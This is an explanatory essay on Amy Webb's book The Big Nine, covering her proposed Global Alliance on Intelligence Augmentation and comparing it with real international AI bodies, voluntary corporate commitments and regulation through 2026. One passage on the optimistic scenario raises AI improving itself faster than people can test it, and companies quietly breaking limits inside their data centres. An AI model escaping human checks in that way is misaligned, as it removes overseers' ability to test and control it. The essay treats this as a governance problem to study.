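# Amy Webb's Proposals for Governing AI in The Big Nine

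## The book and its account of what is wrong with AI development

*The Big Nine* (2019), by the American futurist Amy Webb, is about the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the pressures they work under. *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app*, a *Fortune* article by Lichtenberg (2026), says that Webb founded the foresight and consulting firm now called the Future Today Strategy Group in 2006 and teaches at New York University's Stern School of Business. She worked in journalism before forecasting, and her clients have included very large corporations, parts of the federal government and branches of the US military.

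In Part I, Webb explains what AI is and how nine companies came to dominate it. Part II presents three scenarios that run to 2069, and Part III makes recommendations to governments, the companies' leaders and ordinary people. She wrote the book more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the AI she had in mind was mostly less conspicuous software that filters email, ranks search results, screens job applicants and helps decide who gets a loan. In an interview for CXOTalk's *Emerging Technologies 2019*, she described AI as a system that uses data to make decisions in pursuit of an outcome somebody has already chosen, and much of her argument depends on who chooses that outcome.

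Reviewers liked the scenarios. The *Financial Times* reviewer thought the book at times "reads like a thriller" (quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb's book, "The Big Nine," is reviewed*, 2019), and the reviewer for the technology site VentureBeat welcomed scenarios in place of predictions. The Science News reviewer was less impressed by the remedies and called the closing call to action "somewhat perfunctory" (*Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence*). The book was longlisted for the Financial Times and McKinsey business book award and won a Gold Axiom Medal. Seven years later, Lichtenberg credits Webb with being ahead of her time on the power of the nine companies and the technological cold war between the United States and China.

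### Why nine companies

The six American companies are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), IBM and Apple, which Webb calls the G-MAFIA, after their initials. The three Chinese companies are Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, or BAT. Baidu, like Google, runs a search engine and a self-driving car unit. Alibaba resembles Amazon and also has a payments business. Tencent combines a social network with games, payments and health care.

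Webb says she did not set out to write about these firms but kept arriving at the same names while researching AI for her clients. She said on *Episode 94* of the podcast Voices in AI that "all roads lead back to nine." The nine hold the biggest datasets, design their own chips, own most of the patents and write the software frameworks on which other companies build. They also get the best graduates because they have the best partnerships with universities. She granted that hundreds of other firms, including Nvidia and Huawei, were doing important work, but considered that work narrow.

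In *The future of AI*, an interview with Christensen for the spring 2019 issue of *Rotman Management*, Webb also said that the American companies market their systems as open source, yet a customer who starts using one cannot easily leave. Her claim is therefore more about infrastructure than about who has the cleverest product. On this view, a startup might beat Google at some task and still be working within rules that Google wrote.

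### The diagnosis

Concentration need not be harmful in itself, since plenty of useful things come from a handful of firms. Webb bases her case that this concentration is harmful on four further claims, about investors, the US government, the Chinese government and the people who write the code.

The six American companies are publicly traded, and their shareholders want quick returns. In early 2019, Webb regularly cited a Google earnings call in which the company disclosed heavy spending on research and development, which would squeeze its margins elsewhere. Investors took it badly, and she expected Google to shift direction as a result. Lew (2019), in *Amy Webb on the Future of AI*, a summary of a talk Webb gave that year, describes developers under constant pressure to have shiny new products ready in time for shareholder meetings. Such a schedule puts speed before safety and leaves out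 the slow work of modeling risks, testing systems in isolation and thinking about what they might do in ten or twenty years. The Google story is decent evidence that the pressure exists, though it doesn't show that Google or anyone else skimped on safety because of it.

Webb does not think the companies' leaders are villains. She told CXOTalk that none of the nine companies was evil, although on Voices in AI she made an exception for Facebook when she said the American companies bore no ill will. In Silicon Republic's *Futurist Amy Webb envisions how AI technology could go off the rails* (2019) she called the trouble a "systemic problem" that also involves governments, funders, universities and everyday people. If the fault lies in the incentives, new executives would behave much like the old ones, so what the companies get rewarded for has to change. The interviewer for HuffPost's *Is The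 Answer To Facebook Google Amazon, More Facebook Google Amazon?* was struck by how much faith she placed in big technology firms when many people were suspicious of their motives. Webb conceded that her view might seem "a bit Pollyanna-ish" and said that it came from spending a lot of time with people who work there. Anyone who doesn't share this personal impression will find her later proposals harder to accept, because they depend heavily on the companies' cooperation.

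Washington could relieve the pressure from investors by paying for research that they would not fund. In Amanpour and Company's *Author Amy Webb on Her New Book* (2019), a US public television interview, Webb said that the federal government had once funded basic science and technology generously but no longer did, and that it had no national strategy for AI. AI and Faith's review, *THE BIG NINE*, quotes the book's complaint that the government "effectively outsourced R&D to the commercial sector and the whims of Wall Street." This claim strengthens the one about investors, because without another large source of money, shareholders' impatience sets the pace for the whole American field. When CXOTalk's host suggested that the core issue was concentration combined with secrecy, Webb disagreed and said it was that nobody in Washington, on Wall Street or in the technology companies was planning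 for the long term.

Webb worries about the other three companies, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, because Beijing does plan for the long term. They are independent on paper, but she argues that they have to follow the government's lead. She told Christensen that Beijing had assigned autonomous driving to Baidu and health to Tencent, whereas Apple and Google had competed with each other over driverless cars. She also said that part of China's sovereign wealth fund goes to AI. She connects this with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program to build infrastructure abroad. By her count, 58 pilot countries were receiving telecommunications networks, smart cameras and data-collection methods. She fears that China will export its surveillance and its "social credit" scoring of citizens along with the hardware, and that countries and companies outside the system may one day be unable to trade with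 those inside it.

Webb's claim that the Chinese companies are part of a larger geopolitical strategy is an inference from how the companies and the government behave. When Amanpour and Company's interviewer asked her about it, she replied that nothing on paper would affirm it, but that from her vantage point it was exactly what was happening. The HuffPost interviewer doubted that the world divides so neatly into an American track and a Chinese one. The interviewer pointed out that Apple had agreed in 2018 to store its Chinese customers' iCloud data with a state-owned corporation, so an American company can evidently answer to both Wall Street and Beijing.

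Webb's remaining claim is about the people who build AI, whom she calls its "tribes". They are affluent, highly educated and mostly male, and they attended the same few universities. Before a system can make the best decision for everyone, someone has to define "best", and a group with such similar backgrounds will define it narrowly. Her example for CXOTalk was hiring software that looks for patterns in résumés. Such software treats a computer science graduate who also took courses in theology or comparative literature as an anomaly and discards the application, although Webb would count that breadth in the candidate's favor. Presumably nobody intended to exclude such candidates. The example supports her claim only indirectly, however, because software trained on the same old résumés might produce the same result whoever had written it.

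These four claims describe separate problems. More federal money might ease the pressure on the American companies without changing whom they hire, and a more varied workforce at Google would make no difference to Tencent. Partly for this reason, Webb makes several recommendations rather than one.

### A gradual loss of choice

Webb expects the harm to come mostly as "paper cuts," small injuries that are each easy to dismiss but add up. On Amanpour and Company, she described a text message from her husband that used a phrase she had never heard from him in ten years of marriage. He had tapped a reply suggested by his phone, and he thought it meant the same thing as his usual wording. It annoyed her, and she took it as an example of how a few people in Silicon Valley were already changing the way everyone else talks to each other. The book-summary service Aibrary retells a much more severe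 case, in which security staff dragged an airline passenger off a plane and injured him after employees deferred to a system designed for efficiency.

Both cases rest on the idea of optimization. Programmers give a system a target and let it work out how to get there. In NYU Stern's *In an excerpt from her forthcoming book* (2019), Webb writes that unpredictability is implicit in optimizing. The system may reach its target in a way that its designers did not foresee and that the people affected would never have chosen. Webb also told Amanpour and Company that constant nudging makes people miserable and mentally lazy, and that they begin to forget they have any agency. She said that a slow transition from freedom to control over generations would be worse, in a way, than a single bomb.

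The text message example is weak evidence for such a strong claim. A suggested reply is optional and saves a little time, and many people would consider that a fair trade. The airline and résumé cases are better evidence because the people harmed in them can't opt out.

Webb's answer to these problems is to treat AI as a public good. She writes that many people advocate AI *for* the public good, but hardly anyone discusses AI *as* a public good (quoted in Goodreads' *The Big Nine Quotes*). Economists use the term for things, such as street lighting, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be prevented from using. AI fails at least the second test, because a company can refuse access to people who don't pay. Webb uses the term more loosely. She told Amanpour and Company that AI should be like the air, in that everyone has a stake in it, benefits from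 it and helps to protect it. In practice, this means being cautious. The AI and Faith reviewer quotes her as wanting AI "boxed in" until its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms or there is some way to reduce the risks. It is hard to see who could certify that for such a general technology, or when. Companies under the pressures she describes wouldn't wait for certification unless someone else gave them a reason to.

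### Three scenarios and their odds

The three scenarios in Part II differ in how people respond to the diagnosis. In the optimistic scenario, governments, companies, universities, investors and the public heed the warnings and work together to change AI's course. In the pragmatic scenario, they acknowledge the problems but make only minor changes, because they won't sacrifice short-term profit or popularity, and they ignore China's plans. In the catastrophic scenario, they disregard the warnings altogether, and China eventually builds a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to exterminate the populations of America and its allies.

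Christensen asked Webb which was most likely. She gave the optimistic scenario a 10% chance, the pragmatic one 50% and the catastrophic one 40%.

These figures are Webb's own judgments and don't come from a published model. She calls herself a quantitative futurist and says that she works with data all day, but she told HuffPost that it is "mathematically impossible" to work out how technology and everyday life will intersect, because there are too many variables. On Voices in AI she said that futurists don't make predictions at all. She told CXOTalk that she was having trouble building a model that ended in anything other than a bad or a catastrophic future, which is consistent with the 10% figure but doesn't explain how she arrived at it.

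Webb told HuffPost that an optimistic scenario means people made the best decisions open to them, not that life turns out wonderfully. The 10% she gives that scenario is therefore closer to a forecast of human conduct than of how AI will turn out. By the same reasoning, the 40% can hardly be the chance of a Chinese machine killing everyone in America, which is only one of the many outcomes very bad decisions could lead to. The two more pessimistic scenarios are also hard to tell apart. Webb described the middle one to HuffPost as preserving the status quo, while the Science News reviewer describes the worst case as business as usual, so the combined 90% probably deserves more attention than the way she divides it.

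Webb never presented the odds as fixed. She told Christensen that they moved with politics in Washington, and that the chance to reshape them was "exactly why I wrote the book." The recommendations in Part III are her attempt to raise the first number:

- **An international body**, the Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation (GAIA), to develop shared standards and safeguards. "Intelligence augmentation" means using AI to extend human abilities instead of replacing them. Webb addresses this to governments and to the big technology companies, which would both be members.
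- **Human-centered values** that come ahead of quick returns, for the leaders of the Big Nine and, in the American case, their investors.
- **A national AI strategy** with a real budget, for the US federal government.
- **A wider range of people building AI**, for universities and for the companies that hire their graduates.
- **More care with data and devices**, for everyone who uses them.

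## The Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation and the international bodies that exist

According to a review on Mal Warwick on Books, GAIA is at the top of Webb's list of remedies. She wants it to fix a lack of coordination. In 2019 she told HuffPost that everybody outside China was acting alone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and the European Union had each proposed rules for AI, and Canada and India were working on AI ethics of their own. China had one approach and was taking it abroad. Webb also asked how a company like Google could keep operating under a dozen different sets of rules.

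### Members and tasks

Webb told CXOTalk that states would belong to GAIA much as they belong to the United Nations, and that the big technology companies would also be members. The staff would be AI researchers, sociologists, economists, game theorists, futurists and political scientists from every member country. According to TechTalks' *The future of AI depends on 9 companies* (2020), which quotes the book at length, they would also have to reflect the full range of genders, races, religions, political views and economic backgrounds. These requirements follow from Webb's complaint about AI's "tribes", since a standards body full of the same engineers would presumably have the same problem.

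Webb told CXOTalk that the alliance's members would correct the widely known biases in the datasets, work out what could happen if certain parts of the field advanced, write global standards, and set principles for the companies' conduct. In the book, the members' influence eventually grows enough to prevent a catastrophe, whether the cause is a superintelligent machine or China's use of AI to oppress people.

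Company membership would be useful because the companies know more about their systems than any government does, but they would also be helping to write the standards they have to meet. Webb worries about this less than most people would because she thinks the companies' leaders mean well. Their influence over the standards would depend largely on whether they could vote.

Webb argues that countries and companies would join the alliance for economic reasons. She told CXOTalk that China would take part in a meaningful way only if its economy still won, and the United States only if it could avoid regulation that stifled growth. She told HuffPost that the companies had shown they would not police themselves, but that they faced regulation that could be incredibly damaging, and she thought they would accept a smaller loss to avoid a larger one. The companies' incentive lasts only while the threat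 of regulation is real. Webb opposes regulation, and if she persuaded governments to drop it, the companies would have much less reason to join.

### Best practices or enforcement

Webb gave different accounts in 2019 of how much power GAIA should have. In a Politico op-ed from that year, excerpted by NYU Stern, she describes GAIA as a body that collaborates and sets best practices. She argues that regulations must be specific to be effective, and that AI changes so fast that any rules written in 2019 would be outdated before they took effect. Best practices also become outdated, but an expert body can revise them without waiting for a legislature.

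Axios' *The companies that broke AI may be the ones to fix it* (2019) reports that Webb wants something much stronger, an international oversight body with enforcement power, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It cannot punish violators itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, whose member governments decide what to do.

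Axios paraphrases Webb here rather than quoting her. A few weeks later, on CXOTalk, she cited the IAEA again, but as an example of an organization that states join, and said GAIA would not function as a regulator. The Axios reporter may have taken the comparison further than she meant. But *Defending Global Interests* (2019), her slides for a US Defense Department audience that June, recommends GAIA and adds, "Economic sanctions are drivers," without explaining who would sanction whom. Most of her statements fit a body that writes standards, has no inspectors, and is backed by its members' economic power.

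Her other model, according to Axios, is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where 44 countries agreed on a new financial order and on the institutions that became the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The comparison suits her purposes because Bretton Woods relied on economic advantage, in that only members could borrow from the fund. The Soviet Union sent a delegation but never ratified the agreement, and the other countries went ahead without it.

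Webb's optimistic scenario requires GAIA to do more than set best practices. According to the reviewer for Mal Warwick on Books, GAIA in that scenario limits the rate at which AI may improve itself and puts constraints into all AI systems to keep humans in the loop. The limit makes sense because an AI that can improve its own design, or help to build its successor, might become more capable faster than people can test it. But a company could break the limit inside its own data centers without releasing anything, and nobody outside would know without inspecting them. The GAIA of the Politico op-ed couldn't carry out inspections, so the optimistic scenario either relies on the companies' honesty or needs the agency that Axios described.

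### China's place

"China, too, should have a seat at the table," Webb writes in the op-ed. On CXOTalk she was less hopeful, saying that either China joins because the terms suit its economy, or the rest of the world assumes it never will and builds an alliance with enough people and economic power to have some leverage. In the second case, GAIA's experts would do the same work and also plan for cyber trouble with China. TechTalks adds that the alliance would offer poorer countries a fairer deal, so that none would have to trade its citizens' wellbeing for Chinese help.

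In the optimistic scenario, China ends up outside GAIA and loses influence, but readers of the book disagree about how this happens. The reviewer for Mal Warwick on Books says that China opts out. A chapter-by-chapter summary says that China is "locked out", but later says that GAIA should invite China's leaders and the BAT even though they are unlikely to accept. Both accounts can be right if China declines the invitation and then can't get the benefits of membership. Refusal also fits better with everything else Webb said about invitations.

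An alliance that shut China out would be an economic bloc from the start, and Beijing would have strong reason to build its own, whereas an open alliance could keep inviting China even after it declined to join. Either way, the optimistic scenario is somewhat at odds with Webb's comment to HuffPost that the catastrophic scenario would look more and more plausible unless others found a better way to work alongside China.

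### The bodies that exist

The OECD countries and several others adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019, two months after the book came out. The Principles call for AI that is fair, transparent, secure and respectful of human rights, and for accountability from the organizations that build or use it. The 2024 revision also calls for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Governments that endorsed the Principles have no legal duty to comply. China has not signed up to them, though it endorsed a G20 text that drew on them.

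The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, traces the Global Partnership on AI to a 2018 French and Canadian plan for an intergovernmental panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The partnership that governments launched in 2020 was looser and less ambitious. The EA Crux Project's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* describes it as a "policy laboratory" in which more than 25 countries and the EU work with experts from universities, civil society and industry. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI.

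The UN now has a scientific panel of the kind France and Canada first imagined. Its 40 members, from 37 countries, took up their posts in February 2026 and wrote a preliminary report in about a month and a half. At the briefing on the report, a journalist from Al Jazeera pointed out that the US government had just blocked and then reinstated two AI models, Mythos and Fable 5, and asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, replied that making recommendations was not its role. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations, and that those would come in Geneva the following week.

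The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, prescribed little. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, academics and civil society. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments prioritized building their own capacity, while most other groups prioritized safety. Experts at a discussion the paper summarizes were broadly positive, but some found the talk in Geneva abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue is mandated to meet once more, in New York in May 2027.

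Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization that keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan are among the founders. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. No Western country signed. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues heard called the founding an exercise in optics with no clear commitments.

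| Body | Date | Members | US and China both take part? | Companies' role | Binding? | Power to inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (Webb's proposal) | 2019 | States and big technology companies | Webb would invite both | Full members | No, in most of her accounts | Only in the Axios account |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | OECD countries, the EU and some others | No, only the US | The Principles apply to them, but they don't sign | No | No |
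| Global Partnership on AI | 2020, merged with OECD work in 2024 | More than 25 countries and the EU before the merger | No, only the US | Industry experts take part | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Appointed February 2026 | 40 individual experts | Not as governments | No company seats | No, and it makes no recommendations | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026, next session May 2027 | All 193 UN member states | Yes | They attend and speak | No | No |
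| WAICO | Agreement signed July 2026 | 29 founding states | No, only China | None announced | A treaty sets it up, with no binding AI rules announced | None announced |

WAICO looks like Webb's alliance with the roles of America and China reversed. She imagined America founding the alliance and China losing influence outside it, but China founded WAICO, and much of China's argument for it resembles hers. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes the aim as making AI "an international public good", and President Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the needs of the Global South. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

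Two other recent projects resemble parts of GAIA. A UN agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce. Its members, about 44 in total, include heads of state and company executives. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are on it, so its membership is closer to what Webb wanted than that of any body in the table, but its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and rare earths among friendly countries, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. It resembles Webb's second route, an economic coalition without China, but its founding declaration is non-binding and it deals with supply chains, not the conduct of AI companies.

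Tanner and colleagues report a worry that Pax Silica and WAICO will together harden the split between the American and Chinese camps. Kazakhstan has joined both, which suggests that smaller countries would rather not choose between them.

### Inspectors or a forum

The Institute for Law & AI sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions by what the institution would do. Some would build scientific consensus, as the UN panel does. Others would build political consensus and shared norms, coordinate national policies, enforce standards, respond to emergencies, run joint research or distribute AI's benefits. The GAIA that Webb describes in Politico would set norms. The work on datasets and risk models that she described on CXOTalk would be joint research, and the global standards would need some coordination of policy. The fairer deal for poor countries would distribute benefits, and the Axios version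 adds enforcement.

One organization can have several functions, and the IAEA both promotes and polices nuclear technology. But a company might be much less willing to open its datasets to a research partner that could also penalize it. The Institute also cautions that people who propose new bodies modeled on decades-old ones often underestimate how much has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing rules and institutions to new problems, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

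In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues for a treaty organization that would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance, with the IAEA's inspections as the precedent. Huang reasons that no state can regulate AI alone, because a model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds, and that if states try, developers will move to wherever the rules are weakest. Expert bodies can only make recommendations. Huang calls the proposed organization WAICO, but it would have far more authority than Xinhua's reporting described for the WAICO that 29 countries have just founded. Another argument for inspection comes from the experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard, who complained that outsiders can see little of how the leading AI companies manage risk internally beyond what the companies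 choose to publish.

The main objection is that the countries that matter most won't agree to it. Huang concedes that the IAEA's statute took many years to conclude and that its members often deadlock, and suggests starting with a general treaty and adding stricter protocols as consensus grows. That might help with hesitant governments, but it does less to bring in the United States and China, which, by the UN panel's figures, have about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Under a treaty without them, inspectors would have access to little of that computing power. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. It's hard to imagine the same government admitting foreign inspectors. Inspection would also be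 technically difficult. A large data center is hard to hide, but a copied AI model leaves nothing like the traces of nuclear material that IAEA inspectors can look for in samples.

Countries are more willing to join a forum that is non-binding. All 193 had seats in Geneva, and they would not have come to give up control of their AI industries. The Institute notes that norms without legal force can still change behavior and make stricter rules easier to introduce later. Huang gives an encouraging example from civil aviation. A country that departs from the International Civil Aviation Organization's standards only has to notify the organization, yet nearly every country has adopted them because the others can see who hasn't. That duty to notify comes from a treaty, though, so the example is better evidence for a light legal obligation than for none.

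The objection to a forum is that anyone can ignore it without consequence. At the UN briefing, a reporter from the Italian news agency ANSA asked what commitment would stop the panel's warnings from becoming "another unenforced framework". Ressa correctly answered that it was up to the member states, but this is a problem because they are free to ignore the warnings.

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues propose a smaller step, an observatory that they think the world could agree on now and that serious regulation would need anyway. It would collect facts, including a standard database of incidents and a registry of the most important AI systems. The observatory is probably the most practical of the proposals, since a forum and an inspectorate would both need its information. It would still depend on the companies to hand over what they know.

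### A harmful model, under each arrangement

Suppose an American company releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and a criminal gang uses it to shut down hospitals in Portugal.

Under the OECD AI Principles, which both countries have endorsed, the company should be accountable for its system and should have some way to override or withdraw it. Portugal could cite this in its complaint to Washington. Officials could also record the attack using the OECD's classification of AI incidents, which would help other governments recognize the next one. If the company refused to change anything, the Principles would be of no further help, and Portugal would have to rely on its own law and the EU's.

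A best-practice GAIA would be most useful before the release. Its experts might have foreseen this kind of attack and written a standard for testing against it, and the company, as a member, would have little excuse for not knowing about it. Afterward, the company and the Portuguese government could meet through GAIA, and other members could learn from the fix. Compliance would still be the company's choice. The sanctions in Webb's slides might persuade it to comply, but the United States is the country best placed to put pressure on an American company, and it would be sanctioning one of its own most valuable firms.

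An IAEA-style GAIA could have sent inspectors before the release to compare the company's test results with what it had declared. After the attack, it could demand the records, determine whether anyone had broken the rules and report any violation to its members, who would decide on a penalty. The hospitals would still have to go to court for compensation. And if the company had published the model's weights, the numbers a user needs to run it independently, no agency could recall the copies.

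Now suppose the company is Chinese and China has not joined GAIA. China has not signed the OECD Principles, and inspectors would have no right to enter the company's offices. GAIA's members could close their markets to the company, but the gang could keep using the model.

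## Guiding the companies and a US national AI strategy

In most of Webb's accounts of GAIA, each company would choose whether to follow the alliance's standards. Her plan therefore depends on companies wanting to behave better, and she thinks they could do so with enough support. Mal Warwick on Books quotes her calling the Big Nine "our best hope for the future."

### Why Webb would keep the companies whole

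Webb's argument is mostly practical. She told Axios that the companies have the best people and the most institutional knowledge, so they are best placed to repair what they have damaged. In her view, breaking them up, as the US government did with the Bell telephone company in the 1980s, would be "totally impractical," and ordinary regulation is too slow. She told HuffPost that Chinese regulation pushes companies in the government's chosen direction, whereas American regulation is punitive. She would rather use economic incentives to reward long-term planning and openness about data. In an excerpt on NYU Stern's site, she also urges the public to "empower and embolden" the companies, because they won't change course without a groundswell of support.

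The point about talent and money still holds. In *Tip of the Iceberg*, Aka (2025) finds that five big technology companies spend more on research and development than the federal government's entire non-defense research budget. The report was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funders in the technology industry. But Aka also credits the companies with a unique willingness to lose billions of dollars on risky long-term work. That makes them look like good stewards, which is hard to reconcile with Webb's complaint that Wall Street won't let them think ahead.

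HuffPost's interviewer raised a different problem, that technology companies invest in driverless cars when a city might be better off with more trains, and in health products when it might need free public health care. Webb answered, "I don't know," and went back to how much the companies want to avoid regulation. This is a gap in her case. Google's engineers may know best how to build a safe driverless car, but that doesn't qualify them to decide whether a city should spend its money on one.

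### The principles

Webb lists fifteen principles that GAIA should consider as part of a new social contract between citizens and the Big Nine. Humanity should always be at the center of AI's development, and the companies must put safety above speed. AI should be secure and explainable, and a system that causes harm should be able to report what went wrong. Everybody should have the right to interrogate AI systems. The people who build them should follow a published code of conduct and recognize that they are constantly making ethical decisions. A third grader should be able to understand the terms of service. Projects should follow a "Human Values Atlas," a record of what different cultures value, which does not exist yet. Three more principles would protect the personal data record (PDR), Webb's term for a single ledger of all the data a person generates.

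Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a woman's mortgage application. Under these principles, she could ask what counted against her, and if the system had misread her income, it should be able to report the mistake. The bank can do part of this by logging the system's inputs and outputs, which would probably reveal the wrong income figure. Explaining the decision is much harder if the system is a large neural network, because the result comes from millions or billions of numbers, none of which stands for a reason by itself.

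"Safety above speed" is too easy to satisfy, because any company can say that it already puts safety first. Webb's talk, as Lew summarizes it, offers something easier to check: investors should give developers "more breathing room," and companies should set aside part of their research budget to assess risks. Outsiders could compare that share from year to year if the companies published it. Webb also gave Christensen ten questions for companies to ask themselves, including at what point everyone would accept AI evolving without humans directly in the loop. That question was fairly remote in 2019 but now appears in a draft bill before Congress.

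### Break them up, or bind them by law

Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, published a very different plan the week Webb's book came out. Under her plan, a company with more than $25 billion in annual revenue that ran an online marketplace or platform could not also own businesses that used it. Amazon would have to separate its marketplace from the products it sells under its own brands, and Google would have to separate its search engine from its other businesses. Regulators would also undo mergers, including Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

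The best argument for Warren's plan starts from Webb's own diagnosis that the trouble lies in the companies' incentives. Asking Amazon to treat its competitors fairly would leave its incentive to treat them unfairly in place, while a separation would remove it. Smaller companies would also have less power over the politicians who are supposed to oversee them.

Webb is right that breaking up the companies would be difficult. World Finance's *The great big tech break-up* explains that digital platforms become more useful as more people join them, so the pieces of a divided company may work less well and try to merge again. It considers Google's advertising technology a possible exception. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, thought breaking up companies should be a "last resort," according to GZERO Media's *IS BREAKING UP BIG TECH POSSIBLE?* In 2025, one American judge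 refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and another ruled against the government's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook.

A better objection for Webb's purposes is that splitting Google into three competitors would give three sets of shareholders a reason to push for speed, and she thinks the companies already move too fast. Warren designed her plan to help small businesses and consumers, and it might do that well without making AI any safer.

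Binding law deals with haste more directly, because careful companies no longer have to worry about losing to careless ones. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for systems used in sensitive areas like hiring and credit. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The largest fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. Several of these requirements resemble Webb's principles, but companies must follow them.

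Brookings supports such laws by arguing that industrial-era regulation protected American consumers and competition while the economy thrived. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow."

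Webb would reply that the law can't keep up, and some evidence supports her. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. In the United States, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

But slowness is a stronger objection to some laws than to others. A rule that applies only to models trained with a certain amount of computing power may soon cover the wrong models. A duty to report what went wrong, which is one of Webb's own principles, made sense in 2019 and still does. She doesn't fully explain why a principle durable enough for GAIA would be out of date by the time a legislature adopted it.

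### What happened to the promises made to the White House

Sixteen companies, including all six members of the G-MAFIA, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behavior, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft and to report publicly on what the models can and can't do. These commitments are close to what Webb recommends, so they are a fair test of her approach.

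In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Anthropic 80%. Webb's six companies averaged 58%, with Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, Amazon and Meta at 67% each, IBM at 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, at 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

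A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. Some secrecy about security is also sensible. In other respects the scoring was generous. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

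The individual indicators are more informative about Webb's argument than the averages. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The companies disclosed the most where disclosure helped them sell their products, which is what one would expect from Webb's diagnosis but casts doubt on her remedy.

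Wang and colleagues can't say what the companies would have done without the commitments, and they note that there is still little evidence on whether binding rules work better. They recommend more precise commitments, suited to each company's business, with a public progress report after about six months. Webb could adopt all of these recommendations without giving up her preference for guidance.

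The two companies with the highest scores, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now among the leaders in AI but are not on Webb's list. OpenAI was a small laboratory when she wrote the book, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Principles addressed to nine named companies would not have covered either. Her claim that everyone else depends on the nine companies' infrastructure has held up better, since Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did the same with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew without public shareholders and raced anyway, so pressure over quarterly earnings can't be the only reason companies hurry.

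### Can rivals agree to slow down?

In Webb's optimistic scenario, the six American companies form a coalition with shared objectives. The closest existing equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. They also build the most advanced models and signed the commitments first, so the Forum may have had little effect on their scores.

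Companies can share safety advice fairly easily, but agreeing to slow down costs them money and may be illegal. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12, 2026, urging the industry to slow down together for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, of which only Google is on Webb's list.

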